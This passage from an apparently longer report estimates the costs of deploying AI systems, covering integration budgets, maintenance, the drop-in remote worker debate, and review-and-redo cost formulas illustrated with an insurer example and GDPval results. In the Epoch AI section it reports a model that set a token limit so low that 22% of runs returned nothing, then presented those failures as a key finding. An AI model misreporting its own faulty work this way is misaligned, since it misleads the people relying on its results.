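For computer hardware and software in the United States, they estimate that correcting for this investment would raise productivity (output relative to all inputs, not only labour) at the end of 2017 by 15.9% compared with the official level. They had data on individual firms' research spending but not on their computer capital, so they took multipliers for computer capital from earlier work, including the $12 estimate. The 15.9% figure is therefore not independent evidence for a high multiplier, and Hall's objection applies to it too. For research and development, each dollar of spending implied about a dollar of extra intangible investment. The correction was still small, because research investment had grown steadily for decades and the statistics are distorted mainly when unrecorded investment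 speeds up or slows down.

The J-curve is useful to forecasters mainly because it distinguishes investment from running cost. If an insurer spends $1 million on redesigning its claims process and the new process lasts ten years, the redesign costs $1 per claim at 100,000 claims a year. Charging the full amount to the first year would give $10 per claim, which greatly overstates the lasting overhead.

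### Packaged software, common interfaces and cloud services

Firms have often avoided overhead by buying products in which the work was already done. Armerding described software companies in 1968 that sold management information systems in competition with programs that computer manufacturers gave away. At the 2002 conference, Hall said that American Airlines had spent years and hundreds of millions of dollars on the first airline reservation system in the 1960s, but that a team could now build a similar one in a few weeks with general-purpose database software.

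In Hall's example, if "years" means four years and "a few weeks" means four weeks, the time needed to build the software fell 52-fold in about four decades, or roughly 9% a year. If the cost fell from $200 million to $200,000, it fell about 16% a year. The second rate depends on a guess about the size of the later team, and the example is one economist's remark, not a measurement. It also covers only building the software, and the airline still had to train its agents and agree on procedures with its partners.

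Common interfaces have a similar effect because they let a firm keep its programs when it changes machines. Bresnahan and Greenstein found that sites started moving soonest if their software already ran on several makes of mainframe. Suppliers with many customers rewrote their products for the new systems, and IBM did so for its most important programs. Small suppliers often had too few customers who needed a new version to cover its cost, and firms that depended on their products kept their mainframes longer. The savings from shared software therefore went mainly to firms with common needs.

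Cloud services and software subscriptions turn a fixed cost into a charge for each use, which matters most to small firms. Suppose an insurer would have to spend $60,000 a year on its own server and a part-time technician, while a subscription costs $2 per claim. With 1,000 claims a year, the subscription cuts the cost per claim from $60 to $2. With 100,000 claims, the insurer's own system would cost 60 cents per claim, which is less than the subscription.

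There is little direct evidence on small firms. Coyle and Hampton include the cloud in their measure of computing costs, but a small firm also pays to choose a service, move its records and train its staff. Their figures support the claim that cheap computing is available without a data centre, though they don't show how much the full cost of a working system fell for small firms that rented one.

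### What rate of decline this history supports

This history supports forecasts in which overhead falls by anywhere from zero to about 15% a year. The low end suits work specific to one organisation, such as deciding who may approve what, or connecting a model to an unusual old system. Banks and insurers faced this kind of work in the 1990s, when hardware was getting cheaper very fast, and many were still doing it five years after the change began. The high end suits work that suppliers can do once and sell to many customers. The 15% figure rests mostly on Hall's reservation system, so it is a reasonable upper case for a long forecast but not an established average.

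If suppliers can turn all of the work behind the $80 of overhead in the earlier example into products, and it gets 15% cheaper each year, the overhead would fall to about $16 in ten years. It would fall only to about $48 if half of the work is specific to the organisation and does not get cheaper. This mix varies between organisations, so a single rate would be wrong for most of them even if economists had measured the average exactly. A forecaster can estimate the mix by asking how many other organisations need each item of overhead.

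The timing is also uneven. A small insurer may see no change for years and then cut most of its overhead at once, when a supplier brings out a product that fits its claims system. An average decline of 15% a year would predict its costs badly in almost every year, and after the switch its overhead would depend on what the supplier charges. For a single organisation, it is therefore better to estimate when a suitable product will appear and what it will cost. An average rate works better for a whole industry, because its members switch at different times.

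## Estimating the cost of integrating and maintaining an AI system

An organisation can seldom look up its overhead but can estimate it from the work involved. Much of that work is integration (getting a model into use alongside existing staff and software) and maintenance (keeping it useful afterwards). Both consist mostly of staff time, so most of the estimate is the number of staff days multiplied by the cost per day.

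### A budget for a deployment

| Item | When the organisation pays | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | One-off | Clean a sample of records and scale up from the time it takes |
| Connecting to existing software | One-off | Count the systems the AI must read or change, and time the first connection |
| Access and security | One-off, with a yearly review | Use the days that security staff spent on the last comparable software |
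| Redesigning the work | One-off | Add the staff days in planning to the output lost during the changeover |
| Training staff | One-off, then yearly for new staff | Multiply staff by hours of training and hourly cost |
| Running the model | Per task, or yearly on the organisation's own servers | Multiply tokens per task by the token price, or add up servers, power and technicians |
| Monitoring and user support | Yearly | Count the posts and multiply by salary and benefits |
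| Repairs when models, data or software change | Yearly | Multiply the expected number of changes by the days each takes to fix |

Human checking of the output adds a further cost per task, and audits and legal duties add both one-off and yearly costs.

First estimates tend to be too low. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (2025), which proposes a way to calculate the return on AI investments, argues that organisations consistently underestimate the total because they focus on hardware, licences and the development team. A safer method is to build one small part, such as the connection to a single database, and estimate the rest from the number of days it took.

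Redesign and training are easy to overlook because no supplier bills for them. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell (2026) reviewed 197 articles on what leads to the adoption of AI at work and found individual, workflow and organisational factors, so people may not use software even if it works. Redesign also makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from AI. *Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a heart and chest surgery department that introduced image-based AI together with reviews of how staff prepared operating rooms. Monthly operations rose 7%, but the study could not separate the effect of the AI from that of the other changes. A forecaster who attributes the whole increase to AI should also include the full cost of the redesign.

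To get a cost per task, the organisation spreads the one-off costs over the years it expects to use the system:

cost per task = m + (I/L + U)/n

Here m is the cost that recurs with every task, I is the one-off cost, L is the system's life in years, U is the yearly cost and n is the number of tasks a year. The formula ignores interest.

Suppose the insurer spends $400,000 upfront: $80,000 on preparing data, $160,000 on connecting the agent to its policy records and payment system, $40,000 on access and security, $80,000 on redesigning the work and $40,000 on training. Monitoring and support then cost $40,000 a year, and repairs cost $60,000 a year. Over five years, these fixed costs average $180,000 a year, or $1.80 per claim for an insurer with 100,000 claims a year and $18 for one with 10,000. If tokens add 20 cents per claim, making them free would cut the larger insurer's cost per claim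 by 10% and the smaller one's by about 1%.

The assumed life of the system matters more than the token price in this example. If the insurer replaces the system after two years, the fixed costs rise to $3 per claim at the higher volume.

### What published deployments have cost

Hospitals have published several first-hand figures, but each omits part of the budget. A review of AI in children's medical imaging, *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence*, reports no known comprehensive analysis that runs from evaluation before launch to safety monitoring afterwards. It cites one health system's five-year cost estimate of $1.7 million for four imaging tools, or $85,000 per tool per year, including labour, internal costs and the yearly service fee. The health system still had a net gain because the tools led to additional procedures, but a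 children's service, with fewer scans, might lose money, according to the review.

Some projects are much smaller. *Development of an artificial intelligence algorithm for automated detection* describes a tool that a hospital uses to find complications after heart and blood vessel procedures. It cost roughly €20,000–30,000 to implement and costs €10,000 a year to run. The hospital has not yet connected it to the electronic patient record, so these figures exclude the cost of that connection, which is one of the main items in the budget.

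At the other extreme, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) restates the engineering costs of an older IBM forecasting project in 2024 dollars: $2.14 million to build and $295,000 a year to maintain. Yearly maintenance was about 14% of the build cost at IBM and 33–50% at the hospital. Over five years, maintenance would make up about two fifths of the total cost of the IBM system and two thirds of the total for the hospital tool. Two projects cannot establish a typical ratio, but in both, a budget that covered only the build would have missed a large part of the cost.

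Support staff can cost more than the software. Natarajan and colleagues describe an academic health system that gave more than 2,400 clinicians a tool for writing up consultations, at no apparent extra cost per user. A ten-person team handled installation, training, user support and troubleshooting. If each team member cost $100,000 a year, the team would cost about $400 per clinician in its first year. The tool is also sold for 25 cents per session, so $400 would buy 1,600 sessions. Some of the team's work is one-time, so the cost per clinician should be lower in later years.

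Running a model on an organisation's own servers replaces token charges with fixed costs. Burns, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI costs in large healthcare systems, an example in revenue cycle*, found that alternatives to the models behind ChatGPT classified medical text more accurately and at lower cost. But Natarajan and colleagues, citing the same study, put local hosting at more than $200,000 for servers and more than $100,000 a year in salaries. If the servers last four years and one technician runs them, hosting costs at least $150,000 a year before electricity. That is at least 15 cents per document for an organisation that processes a million documents a year, and at least $15 per document for one that processes 10,000.

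A claim that running the model is always some small percentage of the total cost is weak evidence unless its source shows the calculation, because the percentage depends on which costs are counted. *Inspired Spine Smart Universal Resource Identifier (SURI)*, which describes a transcription system for medical reports, gives monthly costs of $1,000 for servers, $1,000 for development and maintenance, and $50 for model hosting. Running the model is 2.4% of the total if only model hosting is counted and 51% if the servers are counted too. The system costs $24,600 a year, compared with $208,000 for the five scribes it replaced, but the $24,600 excludes the original development and the time staff spend correcting transcripts.

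| Deployment | Set-up cost | Yearly cost | What the figures omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM forecasting system, in 2024 dollars | $2.14 million | $295,000 | Costs other than engineering |
| Complication detection in one hospital | €20,000–30,000 | €10,000 | Connection to patient records |
| Four imaging tools in one health system | Part of the yearly figure | $340,000 on average | The split between set-up and upkeep |
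| Transcription of medical reports | Not included | $24,600 | Original development, staff corrections |

Some published costs are assumptions. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, a Korean study of software that predicts deaths in intensive care, uses a cost of about $890 per monitored patient. The developer supplied that figure based on what Korean insurance pays for other monitoring, because no fee for AI monitoring exists yet. *Artificial Intelligence in Orthopaedics*, a review, finds that studies often underreport the costs of integration, security, training and upkeep. It adds that one party may pay for a system while another gets the savings, which leaves the first with little reason to buy it even if the total benefit exceeds the cost.

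### How much an organisation can afford to spend at the start

A deployment is worth its set-up cost only if later savings exceed upkeep by enough to repay it. With a yearly saving S, after the organisation has paid for tokens and checking, the most it can spend at the start is

I_max = Σ (S − U)/(1 + d)^t, for t = 1 to L

where d is the interest rate. If AI saves the insurer $3 a claim on 100,000 claims and upkeep costs $100,000, the net saving is $200,000 a year. Over five years at 8% interest, that justifies a set-up cost of up to about $800,000. At 40,000 claims the limit is $80,000, and below about 33,000 claims the savings do not cover upkeep, so the insurer would lose money even if someone installed the system for nothing.

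*From Hype to ROI* (2026) derives a fuller condition of this kind, which also accounts for uncertainty about how well the model will work and for the time staff spend checking outputs and redoing failed tasks. The paper applies it to security operations centres, where analysts watch computer networks for attacks. With current models and prices, adoption was unprofitable in most of the configurations it examined.

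The Taiwanese study *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* compares the running costs of a tool that helps nurses write handover notes with the time it saved at three hospitals in late 2024. Over three months, the tool cost $6,397 to run and saved an estimated 1,436 to 2,913 hours, which the study values at $10 an hour. The net gain is equivalent to $32,000–91,000 a year for the three hospitals together. Whether the tool pays off depends heavily on the costs of set-up and other upkeep, which still have to be subtracted from that gain. The hospitals also save money only if they cut overtime or staffing. Otherwise, the benefit is that nurses have more time for other work.

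### Why upkeep recurs

In 2015, well before language models became common, Sculley and colleagues described the upkeep of machine-learning systems as technical debt, meaning work that a team puts off and has to do later. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* summarises their findings that this debt builds up through complicated configurations, dependence on data and poor overall design, and that it can substantially reduce the return on a system. The debt grows gradually as teams defer maintenance and add workarounds.

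Dependence on data is a problem because a model can keep running after it starts giving wrong answers. If the insurer's policy department starts recording water damage under a new code, an ordinary program written for the old code will often halt with an error, and a programmer can find the line responsible. A language model may instead misinterpret the new code and return a plausible but wrong answer. The insurer has to pay someone to monitor the results so that it finds these mistakes before customers do.

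Configuration is also harder to control when it consists of written instructions. If a programmer adds a sentence to stop the agent from rejecting handwritten invoices, the agent may become too lenient with altered ones. The programmer therefore has to retest cases that used to work after each fix.

Language models add another source of upkeep because most organisations rent them and the supplier decides when to change them. These changes can even affect the bill. Natarajan and colleagues report that the same Spanish text used 1.57 times as many tokens as its English version under one of OpenAI's methods of dividing text into tokens, and 1.33 times as many under another. If English token counts and the price per token stayed constant, switching from the first method to the second would cut the cost of processing Spanish by 15%, and the reverse would raise it by 18%.

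The repair budget depends on how often such changes happen. If the insurer expects two new models, five software updates and eight changes to forms in a year, and each takes five days of work at $800 a day, repairs cost $60,000 a year. This amount doesn't depend on the number of claims, and faster progress in AI can increase it because new models come out more often.

Maintenance costs can also keep small users from benefiting when token prices fall. Suppose a new model would cut the token cost of processing an insurance claim from 20 cents to 2 cents, but switching to it takes five days of work, or $4,000. An insurer with 100,000 claims a year would save $18,000 a year and should switch. An insurer with 10,000 claims would save only $1,800 a year, so the switch would take more than two years to pay off, and a better model will probably appear before then.

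Reducing token bills can require engineering work. In one study that Natarajan and colleagues cite, putting 50 questions about a patient's notes into a single request, instead of asking them separately, cut costs by up to 17-fold. A 17-fold reduction would save an organisation with a yearly bill of $1,700 about $1,600, enough to pay for two days of an engineer's time, and would save one with a bill of $170,000 about $160,000.

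Better models may also reduce maintenance costs. According to the account of the transcription system, development and maintenance should cost less as the system improves and needs fewer corrections. This prediction covers only one system, and the account has no later figures to test it.

### Shared interfaces, reused work and AI-written code

A shared interface between AI applications and other software, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), reduces the number of connections that programmers have to build. Without one, connecting N applications to M systems requires up to N × M custom connections. With MCP, each application and each system needs only one connection to the protocol, or N + M in total. For five applications and 20 systems, the number falls from 100 to 25.

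Under the formula, an organisation with only one AI application saves nothing, because it would need 21 connections instead of 20. It does benefit if software suppliers have already built the interface into their products. It also benefits when it changes its AI application, because it can replace one connection and keep the other 20. Natarajan and colleagues recommend designing hospital systems so that staff can replace an AI tool without rebuilding the work around it, since a hospital may otherwise be unable to leave an expensive supplier.

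*EHR-MCP* (2025) describes a test of the protocol on real patient records at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo. Researchers wrote custom MCP tools for the hospital's database, and an agent based on GPT-4.1 used them to find clinical information. The agent was nearly perfect on simple tasks but had difficulty with complex ones. The protocol should save labour if other agents reuse the tools later, but the researchers still had to write the tools for their own database. They did not measure how much labour the protocol saved.

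Incompatible software can also limit how much work an AI system does after installation. *From Pixels to Prediction*, a review of AI that measures body composition from scans, reports that technical incompatibilities kept AI from analysing up to 22% of studies in some clinical settings. If a hospital pays for a system to analyse every scan and the system can analyse only 78%, the fixed cost per analysed scan is 28% higher than planned.

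Suppliers can also spread development costs over many clients, as sellers of packaged software did, although each client still has to pay for the work specific to it. OpenAI (2026) expects its new deployment business, whose investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 companies, to apply lessons from one client to the next. The announcement gives no estimate of how much less later clients will cost to serve than early ones.

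AI can write much of the connecting code itself, and do so cheaply. In a Google demonstration in May 2026, a team of AI agents built an operating system for $916.92 in model charges. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out in *AI as Normal Technology* that the agents' instructions ran to many thousands of lines and that Google did not say how much work went into them. Student operating systems are also easy to find online, so the agents may have drawn on existing code.

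The demonstration is only indirect evidence about integration, because the agents did not have to work with anyone's existing records or get permission to use them. If writing code makes up 40% of the insurer's $160,000 connection cost and AI makes that part 90% cheaper, the total falls to about $102,000. Most of the remaining cost comes from finding out what the old records mean, agreeing on who may change them, and testing. An agent that could read the old software and question the staff who use it would reduce some of those costs too.

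### The drop-in remote worker

Most integration work could become unnecessary if AI became capable enough. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, predicted a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company as a new employee working from home would. The essay expects AI by 2027 that can automate essentially all jobs that people can do remotely, although with wide margins of error. The argument about integration has four premises:

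1. Models will be able to work on one project for weeks. In 2024 they could sustain only a few minutes' worth of reasoning, but Aschenbrenner thought that fairly small changes in training might extend this to months.
2. Models will use a computer as people do, joining calls, reading shared documents and operating the company's own software. Programmers then don't have to build a special connection to each system.
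3. A company can introduce such an agent to its work as it would a new colleague, without reorganising the work around it.
4. Weaker models need so much integration that firms will still be busy with it when the drop-in worker arrives.

The first three premises imply that the new agents will be "dramatically easier to integrate". The fourth implies that the economic value of AI could then jump, because firms will have made little use of the earlier models. Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation or social choices could slow adoption in fields such as medicine and law.

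If the second and third premises hold, the insurer would avoid the costs of connecting software, preparing data and redesigning the work, which make up $320,000 of the $400,000 in its budget. Fixed costs would fall from $1.80 to $1.16 per claim at 100,000 claims. They would fall by almost as much again, to 56 cents, if the agent could also adapt to new forms and software without the $60,000 of yearly repairs. The insurer would still pay for access, security, training and monitoring, as it does for human employees.

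Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, reject the conclusion without assuming that AI progress will stall. They argue that many limits on AI's effects lie outside the technology, so better models cannot remove them. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the path from invention to effect into four stages: new capabilities, useful products, early adoption and adaptation. Adaptation can require laws and institutions to change. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the known costs of not modernising it.

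Their reply bears most directly on the third premise. In a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan argued that AI must learn to handle unusual cases, and that much of this learning has to happen on real tasks inside organisations (Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*). That takes time, especially where mistakes have serious consequences and people do not want to be the test subjects. Cotra asked whether models might learn enough from games, code and simulations to need little further training in a new workplace. Narayanan agreed that this would count strongly against his view. He also said that an agent that could do such work reliably would be very convincing, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, because he did not expect cost barriers to remain significant for long.

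Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish access to AI from use of it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The example supports their claim that capability alone does not produce use, but also shows that a supplier can sometimes remove an obstacle for everyone at once.

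### Evidence from 2026

AI laboratories are now investing heavily in integration. In May 2026 OpenAI launched a deployment company with more than $4 billion of initial investment and agreed to buy a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. The new company's engineers identify where AI would create the most value, choose a few workflows with the customer's managers, and then work inside the organisation to connect models to its data, tools, controls and procedures. By July a second acquisition had brought the number of engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

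Anthropic set up a similar business the same month. *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (Anthropic, 2026) says that engineers will build custom systems for mid-sized companies and support them over the long term. GIC (2026), one of the investors, expects the business to design, build and maintain systems across a network of hundreds of companies. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the business as a direct competitor to the world's largest consulting firms.

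These businesses show that integration still took substantial work in 2026, but they do not settle the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor had already cited the help OpenAI's engineers gave the tractor maker John Deere and its customers as a sign that laboratories were taking on the hard work of adoption. But Aschenbrenner had also predicted that models short of the drop-in worker would need a lot of integration. The $4 billion does not measure what customers pay, since OpenAI will spend part of it on buying other firms.

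Evidence on the agents themselves is mixed. Aschenbrenner's first premise has held up well. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that Google's demonstration adds to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks with little or no help. But when Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own office work in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee. Security analysts also work almost entirely on computers, so their jobs should suit a drop-in worker, yet *From Hype to ROI* found that AI did not pay in most of the cases it examined.

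Firms that already work remotely provide a more direct test, because their tasks, documents and conversations are mostly digital. UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You* reports on a working paper by Gregor Schubert, which finds that companies that embraced remote work early are adopting AI faster and relying less on new remote hires than their peers. Aschenbrenner's argument would predict this, but the finding also fits the opposing view, since these firms had already paid for much of the reorganisation that AI requires. It may also simply reflect a general tendency among these firms to adopt new technology early.

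A forecaster can keep two versions of the integration budget. The first assumes, as in the history of business software, that work specific to the organisation stays at the same cost while work that suppliers can share gets up to 15% cheaper a year. The second assumes that most connection and repair costs disappear once agents reach a stated level of reliability, and the forecaster gives a date and a probability for that. Averaging the two would hide how far apart they are. If the second outcome had a 30% chance and costs otherwise stayed at $1.80 per claim, the insurer's average fixed cost would be $1.43 per claim, but the actual cost would be either $1.80 or 56 cents.

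Engineer-days per new deployment would help to show which version is closer to the truth. If they fall steeply with each generation of models among customers of similar size and complexity, that supports the drop-in argument. The insurer can also record the engineer-days it spends on its own connections and repairs.

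## Estimating the cost of reliability and human review

Integration and maintenance are largely fixed costs, but the labour of checking the AI's work and redoing its failures recurs with every task. On demanding work, this labour can cost hundreds of times as much as the tokens, so a small gain in reliability may save more than a large cut in the token price.

### Attempt, review and redo

Suppose a complicated claim costs the insurer $100 when a handler settles it alone. The insurer decides to let the agent try first. A handler reviews the result, accepts it if it is good, and otherwise settles the claim from scratch. The expected cost per claim is

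M + R + (1 − p)H

where M is the cost of running the model, R is the cost of the review, p is the success rate and H is the cost of having a person do the whole task. The insurer pays for the model and the review every time, and pays for the full human work only when the agent fails.

| Case | Success rate | Model | Review | Redoing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | $1 | $20 | $50 | $71 |
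| Model ten times cheaper | 50% | $0.10 | $20 | $50 | $70.10 |
| Higher success rate | 80% | $1 | $20 | $20 | $41 |
| Review takes half as long | 50% | $1 | $10 | $50 | $61 |

Using the model that costs one-tenth as much lowers the total cost by 1.3%, while the higher success rate lowers it by 42%. Each additional percentage point of reliability saves $1, the same amount that would be saved if the model were free.

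Letting the agent try first saves money only if pH is greater than M + R, which in this case requires a success rate above 21%. Below that, the insurer spends more on reviewing bad work than it saves on good work. A free model would lower the threshold only to 20%.

The formula assumes that a failed attempt is worthless. If a handler can repair the agent's draft for $40 instead of starting again, $40 replaces H in the last term. The cost would then fall to $61 even if the agent never finished a claim acceptably. Repair is not always cheaper, though, because finding a hidden mistake in a long document can take longer than rewriting the document.

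### Errors that the reviewer misses

Reviewers also approve some bad work. If they miss a share m of the agent's failures, and each missed error later costs E, the expected cost becomes

M + R + (1 − p)(1 − m)H + (1 − p)mE

If the AI succeeds 50% of the time, the reviewer misses one failure in ten, and each missed error costs $1,000, the claim costs $116, which is more than it would cost without AI. At an 80% success rate, the claim costs $59.

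A fair comparison also counts people's mistakes. If handlers working alone make a $1,000 mistake on 2% of claims, their work costs $120 a claim, mistakes included. Applying the same error rate to the claims they redo raises the two AI figures to $125 and about $63.

Missed errors may not become rarer as models improve. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the weak spots of Anthropic's newest model are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. They may also be harder to notice. If the success rate rises from 80% to 95% but reviewers miss 40% of failures instead of 10%, 2% of claims still go out with an error.

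Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of professional tax work, has an example of an error that a reviewer would miss by checking only the agent's statements. A homeowner who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly concluded that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it left out that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, which matters if the sale is delayed.

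### GDPval: from price ratios to the cost of finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, applied the attempt, review and redo formula to office work. Professionals in 44 occupations built its 1,320 tasks from their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared unlabelled deliverables from models and from a human expert. The experts needed 404 minutes per task on average, worth $361 at median wages. Reviewing a model's deliverable took 109 minutes, worth $86.

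The simplest comparison divides the expert's cost by the model's. GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per task, 474 times less than the expert, and was 90 times faster. But the professionals preferred its work to the expert's only 39% of the time. If a human reviews the model's single attempt at each task and redoes the 61% of tasks where its work was not preferred, the average cost is about $307 per task. The cost saving therefore falls from 474-fold to 1.18-fold, and the time saving from 90-fold to 1.12-fold.

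| Model | Share of tasks won against the expert | Times cheaper: model cost only | Times cheaper: one attempt, then redo | Times cheaper: repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

Including labour reverses the models' cost ranking. GPT-4o was the cheapest model to run, but it was the only one that made the work more expensive. If GPT-5 had been free, the $307 cost would have fallen by 0.25%.

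These estimates probably use too strict a standard for GPT-5, because they count an attempt as a success only if it beats an experienced professional's work. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts to rate the deliverables that had lost, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". An organisation that needs only usable work might therefore accept about 82% of GPT-5's attempts. The cost would then be about $151 per task, while the expert would cost 2.4 times as much.

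In another respect the estimates are too generous, because they leave out the damage from bad work that passes review. Experts rated about 3% of the losing deliverables as catastrophic, which is at most 1.8% of all tasks. If reviewers missed one in ten of those, an average loss of about $30,000 each would cancel the $54 that one attempt with GPT-5 saves. The tasks also came with full instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length and left it to work out the context.

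### Results since GDPval

The 2025 win rates are now out of date. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2 reached parity with the experts soon after the benchmark appeared, and that the economic effects remained muted. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of the benchmark, scored on the Elo scale used in chess. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 set a record of 1,853, which was 130 points above Fable 5. Under the usual Elo formula, that gap implies a grader would prefer the newer model's work about 68% of the time. Elo scores rank models against each other, so they do not give the success rate required for the cost formula.

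Higher success rates also make review the most important cost. With the 2025 figures for human time, a free model that never failed would still need an $86 review, so the saving could not exceed about 4.2-fold. Near that limit, only shorter or less frequent reviews can lower the cost much further.

Success rates are much lower on less tidy work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, at least as well as a paid professional did. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared, and that Fable 5 later succeeded on 15.8%. Even after this sixfold improvement, the total cost in the $100 example would be about $105, so an employer would lose money by trying the agent first unless the review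 cost less than $14.80 or the failed attempts were worth repairing.

Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, research design, short research reports, interactive data tools and research on AI data centres. According to Stewart, each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would. It made one attempt at each task without human help. Staff scored the results as they would a colleague's, with 100% meaning that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

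*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it, so they stress that the score is not a success rate. The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

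Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that both models also fell short of Epoch AI's standard in November, although they lead its general capabilities index.

When the success rate is near zero, the saving depends entirely on how much a draft shortens the human work, which a rubric score doesn't measure. The score is also a poor guide to when a task will become fit to automate. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI has partly automated that step. On such a task, a model that improves from meeting 90% of the criteria to meeting 100% can save far more than one that improves from 55% to 65%, because output that meets every criterion needs no repairs.

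### Consistency

An organisation cannot tell from an average success rate which tasks will fail, and that can matter as much as how many fail. Suppose two agents each succeed on 80% of the insurer's $100 claims. One fails on every claim with disputed liability and succeeds on all the others. The insurer can send the disputed claims straight to handlers and stop reviewing the rest, at an average cost of $20.80 per claim. The other agent fails unpredictably, so handlers have to review every claim, and the average cost rises to $41.

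*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measured several aspects of reliability separately from accuracy. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than models without reasoning, but their reliability had improved less than their accuracy. When agents repeated a task, they were only modestly consistent in whether they succeeded, and the leading models of early 2026 did not reliably improve on this across both of the study's benchmarks. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

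The same paper found that calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, has generally improved in the latest models. This could lower review costs even if consistency does not improve. If an agent is right 99% of the time when it reports high confidence, the insurer can review mainly the claims where it reports lower confidence.

Newer evidence suggests a larger gain in at least one kind of reliability. Sobel (2026), in *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1*, reports that the share of 26 hard coding tasks completed in one try rose from 53% to 71% between the two versions, as failures that ended a run midway almost disappeared. With so few tasks, that is about five more successes. The test covers only coding and comes from Snorkel AI, which sells data to AI developers.

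### Why long tasks fail more often

Small error rates add up over a long job. If an agent has to get n steps right, each with probability q, and cannot recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing correctly is

p = qⁿ

At 99% reliability per step, the agent completes 10 steps correctly 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. To complete 100 steps correctly 90% of the time, it needs about 99.9% reliability per step. An improvement in q that looks tiny on a single-step test can therefore make a useless agent valuable.

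The calculation is too pessimistic if the agent can notice and correct its own mistakes. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors in ten effectively gets 99.9% of steps right, and completes the 100 steps 90% of the time. Real agents must correct some of their mistakes, or very long runs would hardly ever succeed. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) describes a benchmark on which AI rebuilds whole programs without seeing their source code. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of it, and one of the largest tasks took an agent 19 days without human help and cost $2,600, as Stewart reports. Without any recovery, an agent would have to get 99.994% of steps right to have a 56% chance of completing a 10,000-step run.

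In GDPval, models still won most often on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their win rates declined steadily as tasks got longer. Longer tasks may also be harder in other ways, so compounding errors may not explain the whole decline.

Organisations can reduce the cost of failures by checking the work partway through. An agent with 99% success per step that has to restart a 100-step job after any failure needs 2.7 attempts on average. If the job has a checkpoint every ten steps, and the agent repeats only the ten-step stretch that failed, it runs about 11 stretches on average, compared with a minimum of ten. The expected number of steps falls from 273 to 111 (counting each failed attempt at full length). The checks add their own cost, so this works best where checking is cheap, for example where a program can confirm that the figures in a claim add up.

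### Paying for a better model or for more attempts

An organisation can buy reliability by choosing a better model. Shrout (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 on Signal65 PINNACLE*, found that Fable 5.1 made 42% fewer errors than Claude Opus 5, weighted by severity, but cost $2.46 per correct task, nearly twice as much. Suppose Opus 5 failed on 20% of the insurer's claims and Fable 5.1 reduced that rate by the same 42%. If a failed claim cost $100 to redo, the better model would save an average of $8.40 per claim in rework, for a little over a dollar of extra model cost. On a task that a person does for $5, it would save only 42 cents, less than the extra model cost. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, likewise observe that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

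The other way is to run the same model several times. If attempts fail independently, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

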